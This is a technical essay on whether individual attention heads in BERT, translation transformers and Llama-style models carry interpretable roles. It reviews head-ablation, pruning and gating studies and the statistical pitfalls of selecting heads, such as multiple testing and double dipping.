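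The team kept sentences of at most 12 tokens, in which each role took up no more than three. They also dropped sentences where the linked expressions were less than two tokens apart, so that a head could not score well just by attending to adjacent tokens. That left 473 sentences. For each head, they took the largest attention weight in each sentence between the word that evokes the frame and the words that fill the role, then averaged these weights over all sentences. The test used BERT without fine-tuning.

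The team report that two heads had averages of 0.201 and 0.209, both above the 99th percentile of all heads. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads attend strongly from "agitated" to "he", the person who has the emotion.

That last fact is uninformative. One percent of BERT's 144 heads is 1.44, so a cut at the 99th percentile leaves one or two heads. The usual percentile formula leaves exactly two, even for a relation that BERT ignores completely.

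The size of the weights is only slightly better evidence. In a 12-token sentence with CLS and SEP added, evenly spread attention would give each token about 0.07, so 0.2 is nearly three times that. But the even share is higher in shorter sentences, and taking the largest of several weights raises every head's score. The team also didn't compare these weights with those between unrelated words at the same distance. Dropping adjacent pairs rules out heads that attend one place back, but a head that attends two or three places back, or towards the start of the sentence, could still score well. And an average weight doesn't show how often the head picks the right word, which is what the accuracy figures for head 8-10 measure. The team call the result "limited evidence".

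### What happened when the team disabled them

The more important test was whether BERT needs these two heads. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by setting all its attention weights to 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of tokens in the input. The head still passes information along, but it no longer gives some tokens more weight than others. In the "She fed the cat" example from the first section, the weights at "cat" would all become 0.25, and the weighted sum would change from (1.05, 2.53) to (0.75, 1), the average of the four values.

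When its attention is made uniform, a head that had attended mostly to SEP goes from adding almost nothing to adding an average of the whole text, which changes the input to later layers. This is not quite the same as switching the head off. A drop in accuracy could come from the added average rather than the lost pattern, so it is harder to interpret than no drop.

Disabling either of the FrameNet heads did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. The team concluded that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this semantic information and prioritizes other features. This mattered for the field because it showed that a head's attention map can resemble a semantic relation that the model does not use for the task.

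The conclusion still goes somewhat further than the test supports. The team disabled one head at a time, so another head may have supplied the same information. They also identified the heads in the original BERT but disabled them in the fine-tuned copies. This difference is probably minor, because fine-tuning changed attention mostly in the last two layers on every task except QQP. However, they don't report checking whether the two heads still linked roles after fine-tuning.

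### When disabling a head helps

On every task, disabling certain heads raised the score. The largest gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, even disabling a random head helped on average. Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points. Because of these gains and the repeated map types, the team called BERT overparametrized, meaning it has more components than it needs.

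The gains look modest when counted in examples. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) lists 409 development examples for MRPC and 278 for RTE. If the gains are in accuracy, 1.2 points on MRPC is about five sentence pairs, and 3.2 points on RTE is about nine. The RTE model was also not very good to begin with. It was right 64.6% of the time, compared with about 53% for always giving the more common answer.

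Fine-tuning the same model again with a different seed can move a score by a similar amount. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.80 points in test error across 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base on MRPC. The 15% of runs that did best on the validation examples beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. Kovaleva and colleagues chose the most helpful of 144 removals using a single small set of examples, so I expect most of the gain to vanish on new sentences.

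The average gain from disabling a random head needs a different explanation, because nobody picked the head for its score. All the comparisons on a task share one unmodified model. If that model happened to get several borderline pairs wrong, almost any small disturbance would tend to help. The large gains came on small datasets, which fits this explanation. On QNLI and MNLI, which are far larger, disabling the first layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points. Chance also matters less on large datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy across five seeds had a variance of 18.22 on RTE and 0.16 on QNLI. The experiment supports the claim that BERT can do without most single heads on these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that some heads do harm.

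### Two heads that match repeated words

Kovaleva and colleagues also found an interpretable pattern in heads 2-12 and 4-1, which the models fine-tuned on STS-B and RTE both depend on. On a random set of inputs, these heads had high attention weights between words that appear in both sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a sensible way to judge whether they are similar, as STS-B requires, and a passable way to guess whether one follows from the other, as RTE requires. The team found no comparable explanation for the heads that matter on other tasks.

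This evidence comes from reading maps by eye, but in *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) later tested the same idea more thoroughly in RoBERTa. Their main task was QNLI, in which the model judges whether a passage contains the answer to a question. For each example, they searched the 144 maps for the one with the highest weights between similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed". They found fifteen heads this way, three of which accounted for 87% of the matching. The same three heads did most of the matching on QQP, RTE and MRPC, presumably because all four models started from the same RoBERTa.

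The team then zeroed the 15 heads and retested the model on 5,000 examples it had got right. Accuracy fell from 100% to 75.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Zeroing 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This is stronger evidence than there was for the FrameNet heads, because it combines a describable pattern, a large effect and a control.

How the heads contribute is less clear. Accuracy stayed at about 91% on pairs where the passage contains the answer, so most of the new errors must be on pairs where it doesn't. If the heads just pushed the model towards "yes" whenever words matched, removing them should have produced mistaken "no" answers instead. The heads also track repeated words, which is very different from tracking subjects, objects or semantic roles.

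### Tasks that may not need the relation

A head for semantic roles can matter only on a task that requires knowing who did what. Pham and colleagues tested how much GLUE tasks require this by scrambling the words of one sentence in each example, or by swapping two of its nouns. They used only examples the model had answered correctly, split evenly between the two labels, and averaged the results over BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT.

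| Task | What the model judges | Still correct after scrambling (%) | Still correct after swapping two nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from the other? | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| QQP | Are the questions duplicates? | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | Are the sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentiment positive? | 84.0 | 97.8 |
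| QNLI | Does the passage contain the answer? | 89.4 | 94.3 |

The noun swaps are the most relevant to semantic roles. One swap produced the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", and the model still classified a passage about Phillips managing Apollo as answering it. A head that distinguishes who manages from what is managed would not help a model that treats the original and swapped questions alike.

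These percentages somewhat overstate how little word order matters to the models. When the right answer was "no" before scrambling, it is usually still "no" afterward, so a model that rejected every scrambled sentence would still score 50% on most of these tasks. On RTE, where the score dropped to 75.7%, about half of the "yes" answers could have flipped. But on MRPC and QNLI, word order and roles clearly matter little.

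CoLA is the exception, and it is one of the two GLUE tasks that Kovaleva and colleagues left out. They excluded it because human performance on it is only 66.4 and its method had drawn criticism. Their test of whether BERT uses its linguistic heads therefore omitted the task most likely to require them. They showed that BERT can classify paraphrases and duplicate questions without the two FrameNet heads, but whether it needs them to fill in a missing word, the task it originally learned, remains untested.

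### The verdict of *A Primer in BERTology*

In a 2020 survey of the research, Rogers and colleagues accepted the evidence for grammatical heads. But they judged that most heads do not directly encode any nontrivial information about language, at least after fine-tuning on GLUE, because fewer than half show the heterogeneous pattern.

That statement oversimplifies the original results, since the share on QQP was 61%. It also has the weaknesses of sorting heads by shape. It isn't an independent judgment either, because the three people who wrote the survey had all worked on *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*.

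The survey is more cautious about whether BERT uses what its heads pick up. It suggests that BERT is more likely to have knowledge of grammar that these tasks don't require than to lack that knowledge. It calls the evidence from pruning, which removes many heads at once, "inconclusive", because a study of a translation model found that grammatical heads were among the last to be removed, while Prasanna and colleagues found no such preference in BERT. The survey also criticizes experiments that disable single components, including its authors' own earlier work, because they assume that a given piece of knowledge sits in one head. If several heads hold copies of it, or if it is spread across the network, finding no change after disabling one head doesn't show that the model ignores it.

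## What happens when heads are removed

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that grammatical heads outlasted most others when heads were removed from a translation model. In the same year, Michel and colleagues switched off heads in another translation model and in BERT. Both teams found that a trained model can do without many of its heads. Voita and colleagues also concluded that the heads a model needs most are interpretable. Prasanna and colleagues later pruned BERT using Michel and colleagues' importance score, and did not find that the most needed heads were more likely to be interpretable.

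In a translation transformer, the encoder reads the source sentence and the decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Encoder heads link words of the source sentence, decoder heads link words of the translation so far, and cross-attention heads let the decoder read from the encoder. Voita and colleagues studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. These models have six layers with eight heads of each kind per layer, for a total of 48 encoder heads.

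### Ranking the heads and assigning roles

The team first estimated how much each encoder head contributes to the translation with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the score of the word that the model ranks first and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit receives a share of the score, called its relevance, in proportion to what it contributed to the units above it, so the total stays constant from layer to layer. If a unit's value of 10 is the sum of 8 from one input and 2 from another, the first input gets 80% of the unit's relevance. A head's relevance is the sum of its units' relevance, averaged over many sentences. In each layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest.

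The team then looked through attention maps, mainly those of the highly ranked heads, and identified three roles:

- A positional head gives its highest weight to the same neighboring position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head gives its highest weight to a grammatically related word at least 10% more often than a positional baseline. The team tested subjects, objects, adjectives and adverbs, and took the correct links from an automatic parser.
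- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

The result for objects is clear, as it is in BERT. In the English–Russian model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the best head for finding a verb's object is correct 78% of the time, against a baseline of 41%. For adverbs, the best head reaches 52% against a baseline of 46%. That is a 13% relative improvement but only six percentage points, so this head counts as syntactic only if the 10% rule refers to relative improvement.

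Every model has one rare-word head, which is in the first layer and is much more relevant than the other heads there. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head attends most to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contain a reasonably uncommon word.

The most relevant heads mostly had one of these roles, partly because the team identified the roles by looking mainly at relevant heads. A low-ranked head with a consistent but less obvious function would have ended up without a role. Pruning heads is a more direct test of whether the model needs those without roles, although it relies on the same list of roles.

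### Gates that close during training

Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$, a single number that is the same for every sentence. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. Ideally, training would minimize the translation error plus a penalty for each nonzero gate, but the number of nonzero gates changes only in whole steps, so the penalty has no gradient that training can use.

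The team got around this by making the gates random during training. For each batch of sentences, the training program draws a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution with adjustable parameters $\phi_i$ for each head. It stretches the number to a slightly wider range, say from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. Each gate therefore has some probability of being completely closed, and this probability changes smoothly with $\phi_i$. The penalty is the expected number of open gates:

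$$L_C(\phi) = \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr)$$

Three heads whose gates are open with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a penalty of 1.5. The full training objective is

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda L_C(\phi)$$

where $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the price of an open gate. Roughly speaking, a gate stays open only if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$.

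The team started pruning from a fully trained model. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over functions from the encoder, but kept training the encoder's weights along with the gates. By the end, nearly every gate was almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, so they could remove the heads with closed gates and use the rest as an ordinary model.

Pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in the English–Russian WMT model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15, from 29.6. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Pruning all but four encoder heads in the subtitles model lowered its score by 0.25.

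For the subtitles model, the team also tracked the roles of the surviving heads. With 17 heads left, every role they had identified was still present. With fewer, the roles began to change, and some positional heads started to track grammar as well. The persistence of these roles is good evidence that the translation model needs these functions, but weaker evidence about the heads that originally performed them, because a surviving head may have acquired its role during pruning.

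### Switching off one head at a time

Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model with 96 attention heads in its encoder, 16 per layer. They zeroed each of the 96 in turn and left the rest of the model unchanged. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. The effects ranged from a loss of 0.53 to a gain of 0.24, on a base score of 36.05. At the 1% significance level they used, 96 tests would produce about one false positive by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real, though small.

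They also reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this made no significant difference to performance in any layer. Most layers of the translation model also performed well with one head, but reducing the last cross-attention layer lowered the model's BLEU score by 13.6 points.

To remove many heads together, the team needed an order of removal, because there are far too many combinations to try. They scored each head by how sensitive the loss is to its mask $\xi_h$ (1 for on, 0 for off):

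$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example *x*. The second form follows from the chain rule, because the mask multiplies the output. A single forward and backward pass per example gives the scores of all heads. The absolute value prevents effects from canceling out. If removing a head would raise the loss by 0.1 on one sentence and lower it by 0.1 on another, the plain average would be zero even though the head affects both. The absolute value also makes a head that mostly raises the loss count as important.

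The team removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% with no noticeable effect, but removing more made performance drop sharply. On three smaller tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60%. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone worked less well than ranking them by $I_h$, which hints that these effects don't simply add up.

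To check whether heads mattered only on the original test set, the team repeated the single removals on data from other domains. They used a collection of noisy text for translation and a second set of sentence pairs, intended as out-of-domain data, for BERT. In both models, the effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. A head's importance therefore depends partly on the head itself, not just on the test set. But a correlation of that size still allows for many heads that matter in one domain and not in the other, and the task was the same in both domains.

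The difference between important and unimportant heads develops during training. Early in the training of a smaller translation model, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as one would expect if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass through the data onwards, the model kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

### Fixed heads and adapting heads

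Michel and colleagues did not label heads by role, so their results don't directly show whether interpretable heads are the important ones. Prasanna and colleagues tested this in BERT. They used the same importance score, extended it to the feed-forward networks, and pruned for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance, with five seeds for each task. The heads that survived every time were no more likely than the others to have heterogeneous attention maps (correlation 0.015), the irregular type in which Kovaleva and colleagues expected linguistic information.

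Part of the disagreement with Voita and colleagues is over which heads count as interpretable. Many of the important BERT heads had diagonal attention maps, meaning they attend to the previous or next token. Voita and colleagues would call these heads positional and credit them with a role. Prasanna and colleagues counted only heads with heterogeneous maps as potentially linguistic, so the two teams could draw opposite conclusions from the same surviving heads.

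The experiments also differ in whether the other heads can adapt when one is removed. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) conjectures in an appendix that this difference explains why Voita and colleagues found the important heads readable while Kovaleva and colleagues mostly did not. When researchers disable a head and keep the others fixed, as Kovaleva and colleagues did, a head's importance may have little to do with its readability. When the other heads can adapt, as in the gate experiment, the heads that remain tend to be readable.

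Suppose heads A and B both find the object of a verb, and each adds a signal of strength 1 to the residual stream. A later component works if the total signal reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Both on | A off, B unchanged | A off, B retrained | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, works | 1, works | 1, works | 0, fails |
| 1.5 | 2, works | 1, fails | 2, works | 0, fails |

With a threshold of 1, removing either head alone has no effect. Testing heads one at a time would make both seem unimportant, although the model fails when both are removed. With a threshold of 1.5, the same test would make both seem essential, even though the heads do the same thing as before. With retraining, B can learn to write a signal twice as strong, so the model can work without A at either threshold.

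If each head now has a gate, training can minimize a penalty of 1 for a failure plus 0.1 for each open gate. The total penalty is 0.2 with both heads, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither, so training closes one gate, but nothing in the example determines which. If A's attention map were readable and B's were not, it would be a matter of luck whether the readable head survived.

BERT seems to contain much of this redundancy. Prasanna and colleagues found that the surviving heads depended heavily on the seed used for fine-tuning. Agreement across the five runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At each pruning step, most heads had low scores, and the team could have removed any of them with about equal success. The number of heads BERT needed also depended on the rest of the network. About 22% of the heads remained when the team pruned only heads, and 49% when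 they also pruned feed-forward networks.

Translation results suggest how much performance a model can recover by adapting to the loss of heads. When Michel and colleagues kept only 20% of the encoder heads, without retraining, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept 21% but continued training the model during pruning, and BLEU fell by 0.15. The studies used different models and languages, but those differences are probably too small to explain such a gap.

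*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* argues that retraining a model after removing a head and keeping its weights fixed both have advantages. Retraining is more realistic in one respect, since ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to work with a head missing, and several heads may carry out a function jointly. But after enough retraining, the remaining heads no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, and their roles may reveal little about the original model. Keeping the weights fixed avoids that problem, but the other heads' behavior can still change. GPT-style models have backup heads that can take over when another head stops contributing, even without retraining.

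### Removing heads at random

It may hardly matter which heads are removed if retraining repairs most of the damage. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* by removing heads at random and then fine-tuning the model. Removing 60% of the 144 heads in translation models, counting all three kinds, lowered BLEU by at most 0.15. Even leaving only one head of each kind per layer lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.6. Removing half of BERT's heads lowered its scores on four GLUE tasks by less than one percentage point on average.

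The team also tested whether it helps to spare the important heads. Voita and colleagues had found that such heads are more common in certain layers, so one pruning plan kept most of the heads in those layers and the opposite plan removed most of them. Across five levels of pruning, the two plans never differed by more than 0.4 BLEU, and the plan that removed the supposedly important heads scored higher at two levels. The team concluded that interpreting heads does little to inform pruning.

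This conclusion is too broad. The plans fixed only the number of heads to keep in each layer, and the heads themselves were chosen at random. This tested whether a head's layer matters, but not whether a syntactic head matters more than other heads in its layer. The translation models also had 30 more passes through the training data in which to recover lost functions. After losing a quarter of its heads, the English–Russian model scored 0.50 BLEU higher than the unpruned baseline, so the extra training may have hidden some of the damage from pruning.

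Comparing the two studies is more informative about the choice of heads. Voita and colleagues also trained gates on all three kinds of head at once, and Budhraja and colleagues reused the resulting head counts. The table shows the change in BLEU from each study's unpruned English–Russian model. The last column is for models that Voita and colleagues trained from scratch with the reduced number of heads.

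| Heads left of 144 | Chosen by gates (Voita and colleagues) | Chosen at random (Budhraja and colleagues) | Trained from scratch (Voita and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.61 | −0.65 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.14 | −1.04 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.85 | −1.19 |

The comparison is rough because the unpruned models differ by half a BLEU point, and Budhraja and colleagues swapped the counts for decoder and cross-attention heads. Still, once fewer than half the heads remain, pruning with gates loses less than half as much as pruning at random, so which heads stay does seem to matter at that point. The gates may also have an advantage because they close during training, which gives the surviving heads time to take over functions from the others.

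Budhraja and colleagues looked for signs that the remaining heads in BERT compensate for pruned ones. During fine-tuning, the remaining heads' weights changed by similar amounts in every layer, wherever the pruned heads had been. The researchers concluded that the remaining heads share the compensation roughly equally. But the size of a weight change doesn't show what a head now does, so one head could have taken over a lost function while the others changed just as much for unrelated reasons.

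### Llama and other current models

Researchers have since run similar tests on GPT-style models with billions of parameters, mostly without retraining. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) zeroed one head at a time in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on math problems, science questions and multi-step commonsense questions. In Llama 3, a few heads had large effects, notably in layers 11 to 14 and in the first and last few layers, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 had effects close to zero. Mistral showed a similar but more even pattern. Most heads still appear dispensable when removed one at a time.

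Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead fitted gates to all the heads of a model together while keeping its weights frozen. This falls between the two 2019 experiments, because the other heads can't learn anything new but their gates can adjust. The team used four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and minimized

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

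The first term is the model's error in predicting the correct text *y* after the prompt *x*. In the second, $G_{l,h}$ is the gate of head *h* in layer *l*, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with the gate's value, clipped to keep its effect on the gates weak. The team fitted the gates once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes them open, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them closed. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open even when $\lambda$ is negative, and interfering if its gate stays closed even when $\lambda$ is positive. If the gate opens when $\lambda$ is positive and closes when it is negative, the head is irrelevant to the task.

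On tests of syntax and common sense, about 64% of the heads were irrelevant and roughly a quarter were facilitating. On math, only 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating. The share of heads a model can spare therefore depends heavily on the task. This is a good reason to be cautious about the BERT results, many of which come from tasks that a model can solve with little use of word order.

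Individual heads were much less consistent than these percentages. The team repeated each fit with ten seeds, which changed the fitting of the gates but not the model. On syntax, 68.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.4% were in all ten, or about 14 of its 1,024 heads. On math, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Likewise, in the example above, some runs would close head A and others head B, so each would be facilitating in some runs but neither in all of them. "At least one" and "all ten" are extreme criteria, and more runs can only widen the gap between them, but a gap as large as the one on syntax is hard to reconcile with a fixed role for each head. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

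The gates reflect real effects. Closing the gates of facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct answer, while closing those of irrelevant heads hardly changed it. Heads that other researchers had identified by patching also tended to score high on facilitation. The method doesn't reveal what any head computes, as the team acknowledges, so it can't show whether the essential heads are interpretable.

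Attention sinks provide some evidence on that question because their maps, in which nearly all the attention goes to the first token, are among the easiest to read. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their average attention to that token. Removing a high-ranking head hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. When they removed the highest-ranking heads together, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma 3 4B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%.

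At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6. A model can thus be considerably damaged without losing much multiple-choice accuracy. This also matters for studies that call a head unnecessary because a benchmark score barely changed.

A head's output is usually a better guide to whether it is inactive than its attention map. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models. For most models, the best sign was a small output relative to other heads in the same layer. Looking only for attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average. The researchers could zero more than 12% of a model's heads and keep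 MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. However, they chose which heads to zero separately for each input, so a head that was inactive on one question could be active on the next.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads, which attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token, through the training of three models with about a billion parameters. Some heads lost this pattern as training continued. Some of these became attention sinks, while others began to detect repeated tokens, which is part of the induction mechanism. Researchers who select heads by their induction pattern would therefore include some that are about to become sinks and miss others that still contribute to induction.

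### What pruning reveals about unreadable heads

The subtitle of the paper by Voita and colleagues is "Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned". The second half is a solid engineering result, since the WMT encoder works almost as well with 10 heads as with 48. But the 38 removed heads may still have had interpretable functions. Some may have duplicated the work of the remaining heads. Others may have done different work, which the remaining heads and feed-forward networks took over as the encoder continued to train. Still others may matter only on text that the test set doesn't contain, like the Llama 2 head that is active on code and inactive on Wikipedia.

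The results from retraining also suggest that the discarded heads contain something useful. Prasanna and colleagues built "bad" versions of BERT, mostly from components that pruning had removed, and fine-tuned them again from their original weights. These averaged 0.67 on GLUE, compared with 0.42 for always giving the most common answer and 0.52 for a random selection of components of the same size with random weights. In translation, models that started with few heads did worse than models that started with all 144 and lost most of them later. The extra heads apparently help a model learn, even if it can do without them afterwards.

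Researchers would have to label the heads before pruning to find out whether unreadable ones matter less. They would then compare the damage from removing the readable heads as a group with the damage from removing equally many unreadable heads from the same layers. Pham and colleagues came close to this when they tested the word-matching heads in RoBERTa. Their result suggests that one readable group matters for one task, but they compared it with random heads rather than a matched set of unreadable ones, and the rest of the model could not adapt to the removal.

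## How selection makes heads look more meaningful than they are

Before publishing a claim about a head's role, researchers choose a set of texts, a list of relations, a passing score, the heads to report and the sentences to print. Some selection is unavoidable, but each choice can make heads look more meaningful than they are, and no single remedy works for every choice.

If only one of 144 heads tracks objects, researchers have to examine all of them to find it, so the search itself is not cherry-picking. It becomes cherry-picking if they report only the score they used to select the head. In an honest search, they also test the selected head on data they didn't use in the search and state how many heads they examined.

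### Five choices

*What Does BERT Look At?* discloses that the choices of head and relation both shape its table of grammatical heads, so readers can allow for it.

Authors have the most freedom when they choose which example sentences to show. A head that finds the verb for 40% of objects does no better than a rule that always picks the word two places back. But in 1,000 examples it is still right about 400 times, so an author who wants four convincing attention maps has hundreds to choose from. Those four could look just like maps from a head that is right 87% of the time.

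Automatic selection of examples can mislead too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small using the ten features most closely tied to it. A feature here is a recurring pattern that a second network extracts from the model's vectors. The paper warns that a head with several roles may appear to have only one if features from its most salient role fill the top ten.

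The choice of dataset can decide whether a head looks impressive. In the translation models that Voita and colleagues studied, the best head for finding a verb's subject is correct 45% of the time in the model trained on WMT, against a baseline of 35%. In the model trained on film subtitles, it is correct 77% of the time, against a baseline of 45%. Voita and colleagues suspect that translating subtitles requires more attention to subjects because subtitles contain far more "I" and "you". About 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles. The two models were trained separately, so the text may not explain the whole difference. Still, a paper that reported only the subtitle result would have missed how much weaker the best subject head is in the WMT model.

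The choice of threshold matters most when scores lie close to it. Voita and colleagues require a 10% margin for syntactic heads. If that means percentage points, the best head passes in five of the eight cases on WMT (four relations, each in two directions). It would pass in three cases with a threshold of 11 points and in six with a threshold of 5.

### The best of 144 heads

Suppose that every head in BERT-base has a true accuracy of 40% on some relation, and that researchers score each head on *n* cases. The measured accuracies scatter around 40% with a standard error of

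$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n}}$$

The highest of 144 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above the mean.

| Cases per head | Standard error (points) | Expected score of the best head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 41 |

With 100 cases, the winning head looks 13 points more accurate than it is. On 100 new cases, it would score about 40% on average. If one head's true accuracy were 60%, it would usually win the search and then score around 60% again, so testing on new cases helps distinguish a more accurate head from one that won by chance.

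This is close to the worst case. Real heads are not independent, and chance tends to push the scores of similar heads up or down together, which makes an unusually high top score less likely to arise by chance. Chance also matters less when one head is much better than the rest.

Some samples are small, however. Htut and colleagues report how accurately heads link clauses that serve as subjects, as in "What the cat ate made her ill", to their predicates. All seven of their figures are multiples of 1/27, so their collection probably contains only 27 such clauses. In a BERT with random weights, the best of 384 heads finds 22.2% of these links, compared with 12.9% of object links, and the small sample probably explains part of that gap. After further training on logical inference, the best accuracy rises from 48.1% to 63.0%. If there are 27 clauses, that is an increase from 13 correct links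 to 17, and the best head was chosen anew for each model, so the rise is weak evidence that the training changed anything.

Significance tests also produce false positives when many heads are tested. At a 5% error rate, testing 144 heads that have no role gives about seven false positives for each role tested, and the chance of at least one is 99.9% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each head has to reach p < 0.00035. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass, so if 20 heads pass at a 5% level, about one may be false.

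*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous failure to correct for multiple tests. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many points in the brain without correction and found some that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the mistake using a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. It tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with whether the review is positive. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, although the network has learned nothing. According to the paper, correcting for multiple tests should remove them.

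### Fresh data, random weights and full reporting

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to select something and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists it among the errors that distort a test. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against a blanket ban on using data twice, because reuse does not always invalidate a test. For example, researchers can test all the heads on the data they searched if they use a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of heads tested.

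The cleaner solution is to split the data, as Huang (2026) did with GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. Huang made 200 prompts, each with four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on half of the prompts and picked the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word, then used the other half only to test those five.

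On the new prompts, zeroing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which is a drop of about a third in its probability. The average was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. Luck doesn't explain the chosen heads' effect, since none of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an average effect, and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

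Huang then tested whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Zeroing them also reduced the probability of correct answers to simple sums, and the difference between the two effects was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). A larger run, planned in advance, gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.274). Sums are a poor comparison, however, because GPT-2 small gets none of them right. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the chosen heads did pass this test. For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports the claim that the heads matter on the copying task, but not that they are specialized for copying. A researcher who stopped after the first test could easily have called them copying heads.

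Splitting the data also can't correct a faulty measurement. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of a layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, so it did not switch off any individual head. Its scores were almost unrelated to the correct ones (correlation 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Any ranking has a top five, even if the scores have nothing to do with heads. A fresh sample would probably not have exposed the error, since zeroing the wrong numbers can also have consistent effects.

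Some studies that are not mainly about method now separate selection from testing. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which studies how language models combine evidence, uses one set of conversations to choose the heads that attend most to the relevant letters and another to measure them. It also applies a Bonferroni correction to its attention tests.

A random-weight model, like the control Htut and colleagues used, checks the whole search procedure. It can also expose effects that survive a correction for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe trained on a random-weight BERT predicts sentiment better than chance. This effect may well be real, because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. If so, a correction can't remove it. Only a comparison with the trained model shows how much training added.

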